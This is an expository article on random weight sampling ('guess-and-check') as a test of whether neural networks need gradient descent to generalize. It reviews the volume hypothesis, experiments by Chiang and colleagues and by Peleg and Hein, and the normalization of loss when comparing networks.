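# Random weight sampling as a test of whether neural networks need an optimizer to generalize

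## What guess-and-check sampling is and what it tests

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Its architecture (how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how they connect) fixes the general form of the function, and the weights fix everything else. Practitioners usually find good weights by gradient descent. They start from random values, measure the network's error on a set of labelled examples called the training set, and calculate how a small change in each weight would alter that error. Then they move all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeat. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, uses only a few examples for each step. Procedures like these are called optimizers.

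Guess-and-check sampling finds a network's weights without an optimizer. It draws all the weights at random, checks whether the resulting network labels every training example correctly, and draws them all again if it doesn't. The number of draws becomes astronomical for all but small problems, so the method serves as an experimental control rather than a practical way to train networks. If a network found this way also generalizes, meaning that it labels new examples well, its success must come from the architecture, the distribution of the random draws and the data, because gradient descent played no part.

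### The puzzle and two explanations

Modern networks are usually overparameterized, meaning they have many more weights than they need to fit their training data. Very many weight settings then give zero error on the training set, and a network with any of these settings is called an interpolating network. An interpolating network can still do badly on all other data, because an overparameterized network could in principle memorize anything. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017) in which an image network reached perfect training accuracy on small photographs even when the labels were random.

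Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, deliberately produced networks that fit their training data but generalize poorly. They trained small networks on 11 points with a "poisoned" objective, which rewarded correct answers on those points and wrong answers on five test points. Ordinary SGD training does not reveal that such networks exist.

Classical learning theory offers little help here. One reason, given in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994), is that the standard bounds hold for every function that agrees with the training data, so they cover even an imaginary algorithm that always picks the worst one. Real algorithms presumably pick functions closer to the average. Guess-and-check can help settle whether those functions are average or better.

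Researchers have two possible explanations for why trained networks generalize. One is the implicit bias of the optimizer, meaning that gradient training favours some of the networks that fit the training data perfectly, out of proportion to how common they are. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites a proof of this bias by Soudry and colleagues (2018) for a simple case. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, although countless others fit equally well.

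The rival explanation is architectural bias, a preference for some functions that is present even when the weights are random. One early hint came from swapping optimizers. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes an image network trained with 11 gradient methods and 2 methods that do not use gradients. With all 13, it generalized far better than a linear model. This is evidence that generalization doesn't depend on anything peculiar to SGD, but weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on optimizers in general. A method such as ProxProp, which finds its search directions by solving least-squares problems, still improves a network step by step and might share a bias with gradient descent.

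The volume hypothesis makes architectural bias quantitative by proposing that, among networks that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy most of the volume. The volume of a set of networks is the probability that a network with weights drawn at random from a chosen distribution, the weight prior, belongs to that set. If the hypothesis is true, an optimizer hardly needs a preference of its own, because networks that fit the data but generalize poorly occupy little of the volume. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) treat the hypothesis as equivalent to saying that guess-and-check generalizes well under the chosen prior. They measure volume only within the set of networks that fit, which rescales the volumes by a constant factor and doesn't change their relative sizes.

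Pakman and colleagues object to volume as a basic explanation, calling it "either tautological or ill-defined". They argue that how well a network generalizes depends on the labels of unseen images as well as on the training set. Suppose a task has two classes, and the training labels stay the same while the labels of all images outside the training set are reversed. Guess-and-check would return the same networks, but an accuracy of 90 percent on the old labels would become 10 percent on the new ones. So no architecture can satisfy the volume hypothesis for every task. Pakman and colleagues prefer to start from simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce functions with short descriptions far more often than complex ones, and treat large volumes as a consequence of it. I think the objection limits what the hypothesis can explain but doesn't invalidate the experiments, since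 each fixes a task in advance.

### The algorithm and what it samples

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose an architecture and a weight prior, for example the uniform distribution on [-1, 1].
2. Draw every weight independently from the prior.
3. Run the network on the whole training set and compare its outputs with the labels.
4. If any label is wrong, discard the network and return to step 2. Nothing carries over from the failed draw.
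5. If all the labels are right, keep the network and measure its accuracy on a test set, a collection of examples that played no part in the selection.

A network that passes the check is a random interpolator. Experimenters repeat the procedure many times to estimate the average test accuracy of random interpolators, because a single one may do unusually well or badly by chance.

Studies differ in the prior and the acceptance rule. The prior in the first step is often described as "uniform", but Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded range of weights. In practice researchers use a Gaussian distribution or a uniform one inside a box, so volume always means volume under a particular prior. When the network has to output numbers rather than class labels, an exact fit would practically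 never occur, so researchers instead accept networks whose training error is below a threshold. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.01 and collects 1,000 accepted networks for each training-set size. Their test error does not fall all the way to zero, as one would expect since they fit the training data only approximately.

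Guess-and-check has an exact statistical meaning. In Bayesian statistics one starts with a prior distribution over the possible answers, multiplies it by the likelihood (the probability of the observed data under each answer), and rescales so that the total is 1. The result is the posterior distribution. Take the weight prior as the prior, and let the likelihood be 1 for a network that fits all the training labels and 0 for any other. Then

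posterior(w) = prior(w) × (1 if w fits, 0 if not) / p

where p is the acceptance probability, the chance that one random draw fits the training set.

The accepted network is an exact draw from this distribution, regardless of the network's size. For any set A of weight settings, the probability that the first draw fits and lies in A is P(A and fit). The probability that the first draw fails and the second fits and lies in A is (1 − p) × P(A and fit). For the third draw it is (1 − p)² × P(A and fit), and so on. These probabilities sum to P(A and fit) / p, which is the posterior probability of A.

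Each draw succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, so the number of draws up to the first success follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. If one network in ten thousand fits, the search takes ten thousand draws on average. The number varies widely between searches, and about 37 percent of them take more than ten thousand draws.

Buzaglo and colleagues also describe the procedure as writing down an endless list of random networks before seeing any data, then going down the list and taking the first network that fits the training set. The training set affects only which network is taken. Bayesian methods that average the predictions of many networks use the same posterior, but Alexander and colleagues consider guess-and-check closer to ordinary training because both end with one weight setting that fits the data.

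### Why cost and accuracy are the same measurement

It turns out that the number of guesses also contains the test accuracy. Put the training examples in some order and let p(n) be the chance that a random draw fits the first n of them. A network that fits n + 1 examples must fit the first n and also get the next one right. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(n + 1) / p(n) = the share of random interpolators of the first n examples that label example n + 1 correctly.

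For a single new example, this share can be anything from 0 to 1. Its average over new examples from the same source is the expected test accuracy of a random interpolator trained on n examples. Haussler and colleagues call the same quantity the volume ratio, which is the volume of functions that agree with n + 1 labels divided by the volume that agree with n.

Suppose it takes 10,000 random draws of the weights on average to fit 16 examples, and 12,500 to fit those 16 and a seventeenth. The ratio is 0.8, so 80 percent of the randomly drawn networks that fit the first 16 also get the seventeenth right.

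The identity also shows how fast the number of draws grows, because p(n) is the product of all the ratios up to n. A classifier that tosses a coin for each label has a ratio of one half every time, so it fits 16 binary labels once in 2^16, or 65,536, draws, and 32 labels once in about 4.3 billion. If an architecture's random interpolators got each next label right 80 percent of the time, it would fit 16 labels once in about 36 draws and 32 labels once in about 1,260. The number of draws rises by about 5 percent with each added label that interpolators predict with 95 percent accuracy, and doubles with each one they predict no better than chance.

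With ten classes instead of two, matching 16 labels by chance takes 10^16 tries on average. Pakman and colleagues say that direct guess-and-check has been limited to two-class tasks and small samples because the number of tries grows so quickly with the number of examples and classes. The largest training set in Peleg and Hein's experiments has 32 images.

Peleg and Hein estimate the acceptance probability as N/M, where N is the number of interpolating networks found in M draws, and compare it with the coin-flip rate of 1/2^n. They warn that when the training set is very small, an acceptance rate below the coin-flip rate does not establish that the architecture will predict badly once there are more examples to fit. Random networks are often biased towards giving every input the same label, and a network that does so cannot fit a training set with both classes in it, so the low rate can reflect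 this bias.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The statistical theory of guess-and-check is older than the current experiments. Haussler and colleagues analysed it as the "Gibbs algorithm", which picks a function at random, according to a prior, from those that agree with all the labels seen so far. The name comes from statistical physics, where researchers had studied learning rules with a "temperature" that sets how readily the rule allows training errors, with none allowed at zero temperature.

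Haussler and colleagues compared the Gibbs algorithm, which predicts with one randomly drawn fitting function, to the Bayes algorithm, which takes a majority vote of all the fitting functions, weighted by volume. If 90 percent of the volume predicts one label and 10 percent the other, the vote is wrong 10 percent of the time. A single random draw is wrong 18 percent of the time, because either the drawn function or the true one may be in the minority. In general, the random draw makes at most twice as many errors as the vote.

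This guarantee, however, assumes that the true labels come from a function drawn from the prior. Labels for real images, such as photographs of cats and dogs, were not generated that way, so a modern guess-and-check experiment on such images in effect tests how well a prior over random networks suits real data.

In *Exhaustive Learning*, Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990) used brute force on a small scale, testing every network in an ensemble with binary weights on a simple logical task. They showed that the curve of accuracy against training-set size depends only on how accuracies are distributed across the ensemble before any learning. This is because a network with accuracy g on new examples fits m independent examples with probability g^m, so each added example eliminates a larger share of the inaccurate networks than of the accurate ones.

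The effect can be abrupt. Suppose, for example, that one network in 10,000 has an accuracy of 95 percent and the rest guess, with an accuracy of 50 percent. The calculation below assumes that a typical training set behaves like the average over training sets.

| Training examples | Average draws needed | Share of good networks among interpolators | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 250 | 2% | 51% |
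| 16 | about 17,000 | 74% | 83% |
| 32 | about 52,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

All three rows use the same prior and architecture, but the volume hypothesis looks plainly false at 8 examples and plainly true at 32. Guess-and-check therefore always tests the hypothesis at a particular amount of data. The case also shows that good networks can be very rare in weight space as a whole and still make up most of the networks that fit the training data.

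Neural network researchers came to random guessing through a practical problem. In the 1990s several groups were trying to train recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, on tasks where an early item determines the right answer much later. Gradient descent did poorly on these tasks because the error signal shrinks or grows rapidly as it passes back through the sequence. In *Guessing Can Outperform Many Long Time Lag Algorithms*, Schmidhuber and Hochreiter (1996) tried the benchmark tasks with weights drawn at random between -100 and 100. One task was to classify sequences of 500 to 600 items by their first item alone. Guessing took 718 draws on average to find a network with ten hidden units that classified all 100 training sequences correctly. The networks it found on their benchmarks also classified all 100 test sequences correctly. Published methods had needed thousands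 of trials on shorter sequences.

The identity linking the number of tries to accuracy makes that outcome less surprising. Coin-flipping would fit 100 binary labels about once in 10^30 tries. A success rate of one in 718 means that, on average (geometric mean), about 94 percent of the networks that fit the earlier sequences also fit the next one. The first few sequences must have eliminated most of the networks that failed, after which nearly every remaining network had the right rule.

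In *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999) extended the work and acknowledged the limits of guessing. Adding noise to the inputs of a parity task, which involves deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, raised the average number of draws from 2,906 to 41,400. When the class depended on the first three items instead of only the first, the average rose to around 68,000. They wrote that they would never use guessing in a realistic application, but recommended it as a check on whether a benchmark is too easy.

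Their explanation of why guessing succeeded is close to the volume hypothesis. They argued that guessing works when solutions are dense in weight space, and that it typically lands in "flat minima", large regions where the exact values of the weights hardly matter. They also noted that the range of the random weights can change the result considerably. They had no comparison on tasks that gradient descent handles well, which are the tasks where the optimizer's implicit bias is supposed to matter.

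### Three questions for the experiments

Testing whether random interpolators beat chance does not require a gradient-trained network. One can compare accepted draws with coin-flipping or, as Alexander and colleagues do, with a single draw made without regard to the training data. If the accepted draws clearly do better, the architecture and the weight prior suit the task to some degree, though not necessarily as well as gradient training does.

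It is much harder for random interpolators to match gradient-trained networks than to beat chance, and the claim that the optimizer's bias is only secondary depends on whether they match. If random interpolators averaged 80 percent accuracy on a two-class task and SGD reached 95 percent, the architecture would account for most of the improvement over chance, but the networks that SGD finds would still be unusual. Peleg and Hein argue that if SGD consistently reaches interpolating networks that generalize better than random draws, those networks must occupy a small part of the volume.

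Another test compares how the two methods respond to a change in architecture, regardless of the size of the gap between them. Researchers widen the network or add layers, then check whether the accuracy of random interpolators and of SGD-trained networks moves in the same direction. If both move alike, Peleg and Hein attribute the change to the architecture. If only the SGD-trained networks improve, the optimizer must be using the extra weights in a way that random drawing does not. This question is separate from the size of the gap, because the two methods could differ by a constant amount through every such change, or have equal accuracy at one width and different accuracy at another. Experiments since 2023 have not given one common answer to the two questions, and much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from treating them as one.

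Even if SGD and random sampling produced networks with the same average accuracy, those networks could still compute different functions. Two networks that each score 90 percent on 10,000 test images can disagree on as many as 2,000 of them if their mistakes fall on different images. To show that SGD fully behaves like random sampling, a study would have to show that both methods produce the same functions with similar frequencies.

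This stronger claim is the interesting one for researchers in AI alignment, who try to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend. Several different behaviours may fit the same training data, and developers would like to know in advance which one training will produce. If training resembles random sampling, the volume of weight space corresponding to each behaviour would help predict this.

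Direct sampling can measure how often a given function turns up only in tiny cases, so Mingard and colleagues (2021) ran the test indirectly. They replaced the actual draws with a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation of very wide random networks, and concluded that SGD behaves much like a Bayesian sampler. Peleg and Hein reply that the approximation requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks.

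## The first comparison with gradient training on images

Chiang and colleagues named the volume hypothesis and established guess-and-check as the way to test it in a paper at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations. They wanted to explain why larger networks usually do better on new data, even though they can compute more functions and so have more ways to fit the training data and fail on everything else. They proposed that good solutions take up more of the volume than bad ones, even in a large network.

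*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) quotes their original wording, which attributes the bias of neural networks to "the volume disparity of different basins in the loss landscape". The loss measures the error that an optimizer reduces, the loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights, and a basin is a low-lying region of that landscape.

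### Networks that fit the data and fail

The argument works only if there are bad solutions, meaning networks that fit the training data but don't generalize. If every network that fit the data also generalized, there would be nothing for the optimizer or the volume to explain. Chiang and colleagues use small poisoned networks, with 2 to 20 hidden neurons, to show that bad solutions exist. SGD itself produced these networks, so ordinary training must avoid such solutions for some reason other than SGD being unable to reach them.

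Bad solutions can also lie close to the path that SGD takes. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, an earlier study that shares two authors with this one, trained a network with SGD on a toy problem of points along a spiral. It saved the weights after every tenth pass through the data and started a poisoned optimizer from each saved setting. The optimizer easily found a badly generalizing solution close to every one of them. This closeness is little evidence of how much volume bad solutions occupy, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, one can lie near every point on the path even if they make up a tiny share of the neighbourhood.

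In *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides for a talk on the study, Chiang, Ni and colleagues report a more extreme case with real images. The network is LeNet, a 1998 design with two convolutional layers, which pass small filters across the image, followed by three fully connected layers. Their version has more than 10,000 weights. It can label every training image correctly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong.

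That network, which fits every training image and gets every test image wrong, is more unusual than one that memorizes its training images and guesses on the rest. It has to separate the two classes perfectly, swap their labels, and make an exception for each training image. The example proves that terrible interpolating networks exist, but it doesn't show how much of the weight space they occupy. Random sampling may very rarely find a function that combines a reversed rule with a list of exceptions.

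### The design

For the main experiments, Chiang and colleagues used pairs of classes from two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The training sets had between 2 and 32 images. Even with 32 images, a LeNet with 10,000 weights has over 300 weights per image, so the networks were heavily overparameterized throughout.

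Guess-and-check drew each weight uniformly between -1 and 1. The competing networks were trained with SGD, starting from weights in the same range. This choice of range makes no difference to guess-and-check but turned out to handicap SGD. The code that Chiang and colleagues released trains many models in parallel on different machines and collects the results in a shared database, which suggests how much computation guessing takes even for 32 images.

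### Why training loss has to be normalized

All the networks in the comparison have zero training error, but some separate the training images more decisively than others. Training loss normally measures this. In a two-class task, let the margin m of an example be the network's output for the right class minus its output for the wrong class. The usual loss for that example is

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

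and the training loss is the average over the training set. A correct label means that m is above zero, which puts the loss below log 2, or about 0.693. As the margin grows, the loss falls towards zero.

Raw loss is not a useful way to compare two networks that both fit the data, because scaling up a network's weights can lower its loss without changing any prediction. LeNet here uses ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Peleg and Hein explain that, ignoring bias terms, multiplying all the weights in one layer of such a network by a positive number multiplies the outputs by the same number. Doubling every weight in LeNet's five layers therefore multiplies the outputs by 2^5, or 32. A margin of 0.1 becomes 3.2 and its loss drops from 0.644 to 0.040, though every image keeps the same predicted label. Scaling up further could bring the loss of any accepted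 random network arbitrarily close to zero.

Chiang and colleagues therefore divide the weights of each layer by their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, before they calculate the loss. They do this for both methods. In the notation of Peleg and Hein, the normalized margin is

m / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_L‖)

where ‖W₁‖ is the norm of the first layer's weights and L is the number of layers. If every weight doubles, the top and the bottom of the fraction both grow by a factor of 32 and the result stays the same. A network now gets a low loss only if its margins are large for the size of its weights.

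Chiang and colleagues then sorted the networks from both methods into bins by normalized loss and compared test accuracy within each bin. In the experiment on 16 MNIST images with networks of different widths, the bins run from 0.3 to 0.65. The upper end is close to 0.693, the loss of a network with no margin. If all 16 images had the same normalized margin, a loss of 0.65 would correspond to a margin of about 0.09, and a loss of 0.3 to a margin of about 1.05. Networks at the lower end would then separate the training images by about twelve times as much, relative to the size of their weights, as those at the upper end.

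### Results inside the bins

On both image collections, Chiang and colleagues found that random interpolators performed very similarly to SGD-trained networks with the same normalized loss. On MNIST, the random networks also did much better than linear models, which classify by a weighted sum of the pixels. With 784 pixel weights, a linear model also has far more than it needs to fit 32 images, so the random LeNets' advantage must come from the kind of function they compute, not from a better fit to the training set. This is good evidence for the weaker claim that architecture and random weights carry useful information about images by themselves.

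Among networks with 100 percent training accuracy, test accuracy also rose as normalized loss fell. This held for random interpolators, so the link between larger margins and better generalization does not depend on an optimizer. Chiang and colleagues list the reason for this link among their open questions. The link also complicates their hypothesis, because it makes the average test accuracy of random interpolators depend on which losses take up most of the volume, and most accepted draws have high losses.

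The last main finding is that, within a bin, wider random networks had better test accuracy than narrow ones. Chiang and colleagues concluded that larger models have a better volume bias, which would explain the puzzle they began with. But this conclusion assumes that a normalized loss of, say, 0.4 means the same thing in a narrow network as in a wide one, which Peleg and Hein dispute. Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check gets worse with width in a simpler mathematical model.

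Chiang and colleagues summed up their results by writing that "volume bias alone allows neural network to generalize in low data regime". This is true if "generalize" means doing clearly better than chance or than a linear model. But it is easy to read as a claim that random interpolators are as good as SGD-trained ones, and the abstract encourages this reading by calling the accuracy of the gradient-free methods "comparable to SGD" without mentioning the bins. Most later accounts also omit the bins. Buzaglo and colleagues, for example, write that the sampled networks generalized as well as SGD in small-scale experiments. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, still cite the study when they ask whether theorists pay too much attention to particular optimizers.

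In the same slides, Chiang and colleagues compare two decision boundaries, one with more than 10,000 times the volume of the other. They suggest that such differences might explain why image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool the classifier. On this view, the architecture would favour fragile boundaries for the same reason it favours accurate ones, which is that they have more volume. Chiang and colleagues leave testing this idea to future work.

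### What a comparison at equal loss leaves out

Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison depends heavily on the bins. They write that SGD does "much much better" when one averages over all the networks from each method without binning them, because most of the networks that guess-and-check finds have higher losses.

The following invented example shows how both results can hold at once. The two methods have the same accuracy at each level of loss, but their networks are spread differently across the levels.

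| Normalized loss | Test accuracy, both methods | Share of random interpolators | Share of SGD-trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 80% | 10% |
| Middle | 85% | 18% | 30% |
| Low | 95% | 2% | 60% |

A comparison within bins finds no difference at all. Yet the random interpolators average 77.2 percent and the SGD-trained networks average 90 percent.

In general, write s(b) and g(b) for the shares of SGD-trained networks and random interpolators that fall in bin b, and S(b) and G(b) for their average accuracies in that bin. Then the overall gap between the methods is

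Σ s(b) × [S(b) − G(b)] + Σ [s(b) − g(b)] × G(b)

where both sums run over all the bins. The left-hand sum collects the differences in accuracy between networks with the same loss. The right-hand sum collects the effect of SGD landing in different bins from random draws. Chiang and colleagues found the left-hand sum to be small. Their comparison sets the right-hand sum aside, and that is where the whole gap of 12.8 points comes from in the example.

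Medical researchers face the same issue when a treatment works through something they can measure. Suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. Researchers who compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure may find equal numbers of strokes. They would learn something about how the drug works, but they would be wrong to conclude that it does nothing.

Similarly, equal accuracy within bins doesn't show that SGD has no useful bias. A tendency to end up at low normalized loss is itself an implicit bias, since SGD then reaches some interpolating networks far more often than their volume predicts. This tendency doesn't follow simply from minimizing the loss, because SGD works on the raw loss. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, SGD could keep lowering the raw loss by enlarging the weights, without changing the normalized loss. If the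 normalized loss also falls, SGD has moved toward large margins even though its objective didn't require it. The theorem by Soudry and colleagues describes such a tendency in the linear case. Sorting by normalized loss therefore removes much of the effect that the experiment was meant to look for.

The result inside the bins still narrows down what SGD could be contributing. Researchers have proposed that SGD has many other preferences, such as for flat regions of the loss landscape or low-rank weight matrices. If any of these improved generalization separately from the margin, SGD-trained networks should beat random ones at equal loss, but in these experiments they mostly did not. This suggests that the architecture makes large-margin networks generalize well and the optimizer produces the large margins.

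An optimizer would not be strictly necessary even for that. Guess-and-check could accept only networks that fit the data and also have a low normalized loss. In the example above, this would take 50 times as many draws, since only 2 percent of random interpolators qualify, and the accepted networks would average 95 percent. So a version of the volume hypothesis survives, in which good networks occupy most of the volume among those that fit the data with a large margin. This is weaker than the claim about all networks that fit the data, because the architecture and training labels do not by themselves impose a large margin.

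Even the comparison within bins has practical limits. Each bin covers a range of losses, so the two groups can still differ in loss if SGD-trained networks cluster at the lower end and random ones at the upper end. Each bin also needs enough networks of both kinds. Low-loss bins contain few random interpolators, so their averages are the least certain where SGD does best. The problem gets worse as SGD improves. When Peleg and Hein gave SGD a better starting point, they judged a comparison by bins essentially impossible because the two methods reached such different losses.

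The size of the gap without bins also depends on how one runs SGD. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment on the digits 0 and 7 with 16 training images, weights between -1 and 1, and 2,000 networks from each method. SGD averaged 83.6 percent and guess-and-check 82.8 percent over all the networks, which is hard to reconcile with "much much better". They attribute the near tie to the starting weights, which are so large that SGD almost stops improving a network once it fits the data.

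## The comparison repeated with standard initialization

In a paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Peleg and Hein traced the near tie between SGD and guess-and-check to one setting, the size of the random weights from which SGD starts. When they started SGD the way practitioners normally do, it did much better on the same images, while the accuracy of guess-and-check hardly changed.

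### Networks, tasks and training

Peleg and Hein kept the LeNet that Chiang and colleagues had used and added two architectures. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, so its design does not reflect the layout of an image. The other is a small residual network (ResNet) with eight convolutional layers and shortcuts that carry signals past some of them. On CIFAR-10, the full-width LeNet has 61,326 weights, the MLP 101,768 and the ResNet 58,350.

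Every task has two classes. The main pairs are the digits 0 and 7 from MNIST and birds and ships from CIFAR-10. Other pairs, such as 3 and 5 or deer and trucks, serve as checks. Most training sets have at most 32 digits or 24 photographs. The test sets are much larger. The one for 0 and 7 has 2,008 images, so one percentage point of accuracy is about 20 images.

SGD ran without the usual aids to generalization, such as training on altered copies of the images or penalizing large weights. Those aids could have given it an advantage unrelated to gradient descent. It used two images per step and a fixed step size, and made 60 passes through the training set, so a set of 16 images took 480 steps. Almost every run reached zero training error, and Peleg and Hein discarded the few that didn't.

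### Why the size of the starting weights matters only to SGD

Rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its predicted labels, so the size of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check. Drawing weights from [-0.2, 0.2] is the same as drawing them from [-1, 1] and dividing by five, so the same draws pass the check under both priors and the accepted networks have the same test accuracy.

Strictly, this argument requires a network without bias terms, which are constants added to each unit's input. The LeNets have bias terms, though these make up only 13 of the 269 adjustable numbers in the smallest one. In practice the biases made little difference. Peleg and Hein tried four priors, including a Gaussian one, and random interpolators had similar test accuracy under all of them.

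SGD usually starts from Kaiming initialization, which gives each layer its own range of weights so that signals stay roughly the same size as they pass through the network. In the standard uniform version, a layer's weights lie between −√(6/n) and √(6/n), where n is the number of inputs to each unit. The five layers of the full-width LeNet for MNIST have 25, 150, 256, 120 and 84 inputs per unit, so their limits are about ±0.49, ±0.20, ±0.15, ±0.22 and ±0.27.

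Weights drawn from [-1, 1] are about 2.0, 5.0, 6.5, 4.5 and 3.7 times as large as the Kaiming weights in the five layers. Without bias terms, these factors multiply to make the network's outputs about 1,100 times as large as those of the matching Kaiming network, but both networks assign the same label to every image.

Large outputs nearly stop SGD once the network fits the data. For the loss log(1 + e^(−m)), the slope with respect to the margin m is

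−1 / (1 + e^m)

and this slope is a factor in the gradient of every weight. When an example has a large negative margin, meaning that the network labels it wrongly, the factor is close to −1 and SGD makes a strong correction. When the label is right, the factor shrinks exponentially as the margin grows.

Suppose a training image has a margin of 0.02 in the Kaiming network. The factor is then about −0.495, and SGD keeps increasing the margin. In the matching [-1, 1] network, the margin is about 22 and the factor is about −3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The other factors in the gradient grow with the size of the weights, but only by a few hundred times, which is far too little to offset this decrease.

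Peleg and Hein tracked the size of the gradient during training and found that with weights initialized in [-1, 1], SGD essentially stopped as soon as the network labelled all the training images correctly, which left the images close to the decision boundary. With Kaiming initialization or weights initialized in [-0.2, 0.2], SGD kept improving the network after that point.

### The result for 0 and 7

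With weights drawn from [-1, 1], SGD had reached 83.6 percent on the digits 0 and 7, and guess-and-check 82.8 percent. When Peleg and Hein initialized the networks with the standard scheme, SGD rose to 96.3 percent, while guess-and-check barely changed. All these networks were trained on the same 16 images, so the exact figures are specific to that set. But the same pattern appeared with 4 and 32 images, with the digits 3 and 5, and with two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

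The advantage comes from SGD and its starting point together, since researchers adopted Kaiming initialization because SGD works well with it. SGD has no single implicit bias that holds for every initialization. The volume hypothesis still doesn't explain the results. Shrinking the range of the weights raises the accuracy of SGD by almost 13 points but leaves the volume of each classifier practically unchanged, so something other than volume must account for the rise.

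The results from the new starting point also cast doubt on the finding by Chiang and colleagues that the two methods have equal accuracy at equal normalized loss. Peleg and Hein call that finding an artifact of SGD's poor convergence. Properly initialized SGD leaves few networks to compare within a loss bin, so they also tested its networks after a single pass through the data (eight steps with 16 images), when their losses still resembled those of random interpolators. Even then, the SGD networks had better test accuracy than random ones in the same bin. This counts against the idea that SGD helps only by producing larger margins, at least as measured by normalized loss.

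### Starting SGD from random interpolators

In another experiment, Peleg and Hein used guess-and-check to draw 500 interpolators for 0 and 7 from the Kaiming uniform prior, then trained each one with SGD on the 16 images it already fitted. Average test accuracy rose from 82.5 percent to 95 percent, and almost every network improved.

SGD could keep increasing the margins of images that the network already labelled correctly. The training images were the same as before and gave no new information about the digits, so the improvement must come from SGD's bias towards some of the networks that fit those images over others.

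This tests the volume hypothesis quite directly, because the 500 starting networks are a random sample from the volume of networks that fit the data. If a region holds a tenth of that volume, about 50 of the 500 should start in it. If networks as good as those SGD reaches had occupied most of the volume, most of the 500 would have been that good from the start, and SGD could have improved them only a little.

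The two averages alone would not establish this. Suppose that 72 percent of random interpolators had an accuracy of 95 percent and the other 28 percent performed at chance. Their average would be about 82.4 percent, almost exactly what Peleg and Hein measured, although good networks would occupy most of the volume. But then SGD could have substantially improved only about a quarter of the networks, and the rest would have been as likely to get worse as to improve. Almost all of them improved, which rules this out.

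It is harder to say how small a volume the better networks occupy. A sample of 500 will probably miss a region whether it holds a thousandth of the volume or a billionth.

The retrained networks ended with about the same losses and accuracies as networks that SGD had trained from a standard initialization. So SGD could get from nearly all of the random interpolators to a good network. Chiang and colleagues stated their hypothesis in terms of basins, and a basin can contain both mediocre networks on its slopes and good ones further down. The result is therefore compatible with the claim that most of the volume lies in basins that lead to good networks. But in that version of the hypothesis, an optimizer still has to move the network down the slope, so volume alone cannot explain generalization.

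### How much of SGD's accuracy random sampling reaches

Whether 82.8 percent counts as close to 96.3 percent depends on the measure. Random interpolators are 32.8 points above the 50 percent of coin-flipping and SGD-trained networks are 46.3 points above it, so random sampling covers

(82.8 − 50) / (96.3 − 50) = 0.71

or about 71 percent of the distance. Counting mistakes gives a different impression. Random interpolators mislabel 17.2 percent of the test images and SGD-trained networks 3.7 percent, an error rate 4.6 times as high. Out of 2,008 images, coin-flipping gets about 1,004 wrong, the average random interpolator about 345, and the average SGD-trained network about 74.

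The 71 percent is good evidence that the architecture and the weight prior suit the task. With only 16 training images and no gradient, they eliminate about two thirds of the errors that coin-flipping would produce. At least for these digits, random interpolators do more than memorize the training images and guess on the rest.

The 71 percent figure depends on how well one runs SGD, so it should not be read as the share of generalization that the architecture explains. The same random interpolators cover 98 percent of the distance when compared with SGD started from [-1, 1]. SGD also always works on some architecture, and its preference for certain weights might be useless on a different one, so the other 29 percent is not what SGD would achieve by itself.

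The error ratio is better evidence on whether SGD's bias is secondary. SGD makes 78 percent fewer mistakes than random interpolators, which is hard to call a minor correction. But the ratio also has a weakness, because it grows without limit as SGD approaches perfect accuracy. If SGD reached 99.9 percent accuracy, random interpolators would make 172 times as many mistakes, yet they would still achieve 66 percent of SGD's improvement over chance.

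Both measures compare averages, so they don't show how accuracy varies among random interpolators. The networks that SGD improved one by one are more informative about the volume claim than either measure.

### How the choice of normalized loss reverses a result

Peleg and Hein also dispute the finding by Chiang and colleagues that wider random networks do better at equal normalized loss. They think the finding depends on an unsuitable normalization. They argue that dividing by the layer norms is fine for networks of the same architecture but does not put networks of different widths on the same scale.

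Their alternative starts from the geometry of the classifier. Let g(x) be the network's output for one class minus its output for the other when the input is image x. The sign of g(x) determines the label, and g is zero on the decision boundary. The Lipschitz constant L of g is the fastest rate at which g can change as the image changes. If the image moves by a distance d, measured across all its pixel values, g changes by at most L × d. The normalized margin is then

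ρ(x) = g(x) / L

Rescaling the weights multiplies g and L by the same number, so it has no effect on ρ. The ratio also has a direct interpretation. For any point z on the decision boundary, g(z) = 0, and therefore

|g(x)| = |g(x) − g(z)| ≤ L × ‖x − z‖

Dividing by L shows that |ρ(x)| is at most the distance from the image to the boundary. For example, if g(x) is 6 and L is 3, the image must change by a distance of at least 2 before its label changes.

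The true L of a neural network is difficult to find, so Peleg and Hein estimate it as the largest gradient of g with respect to the pixels across all training and test images. g may be steeper at other points, so the estimate can be too low, and ρ can then be larger than the true distance to the boundary. They put the resulting margin into the ordinary loss formula and call the result the Lipschitz normalized loss.

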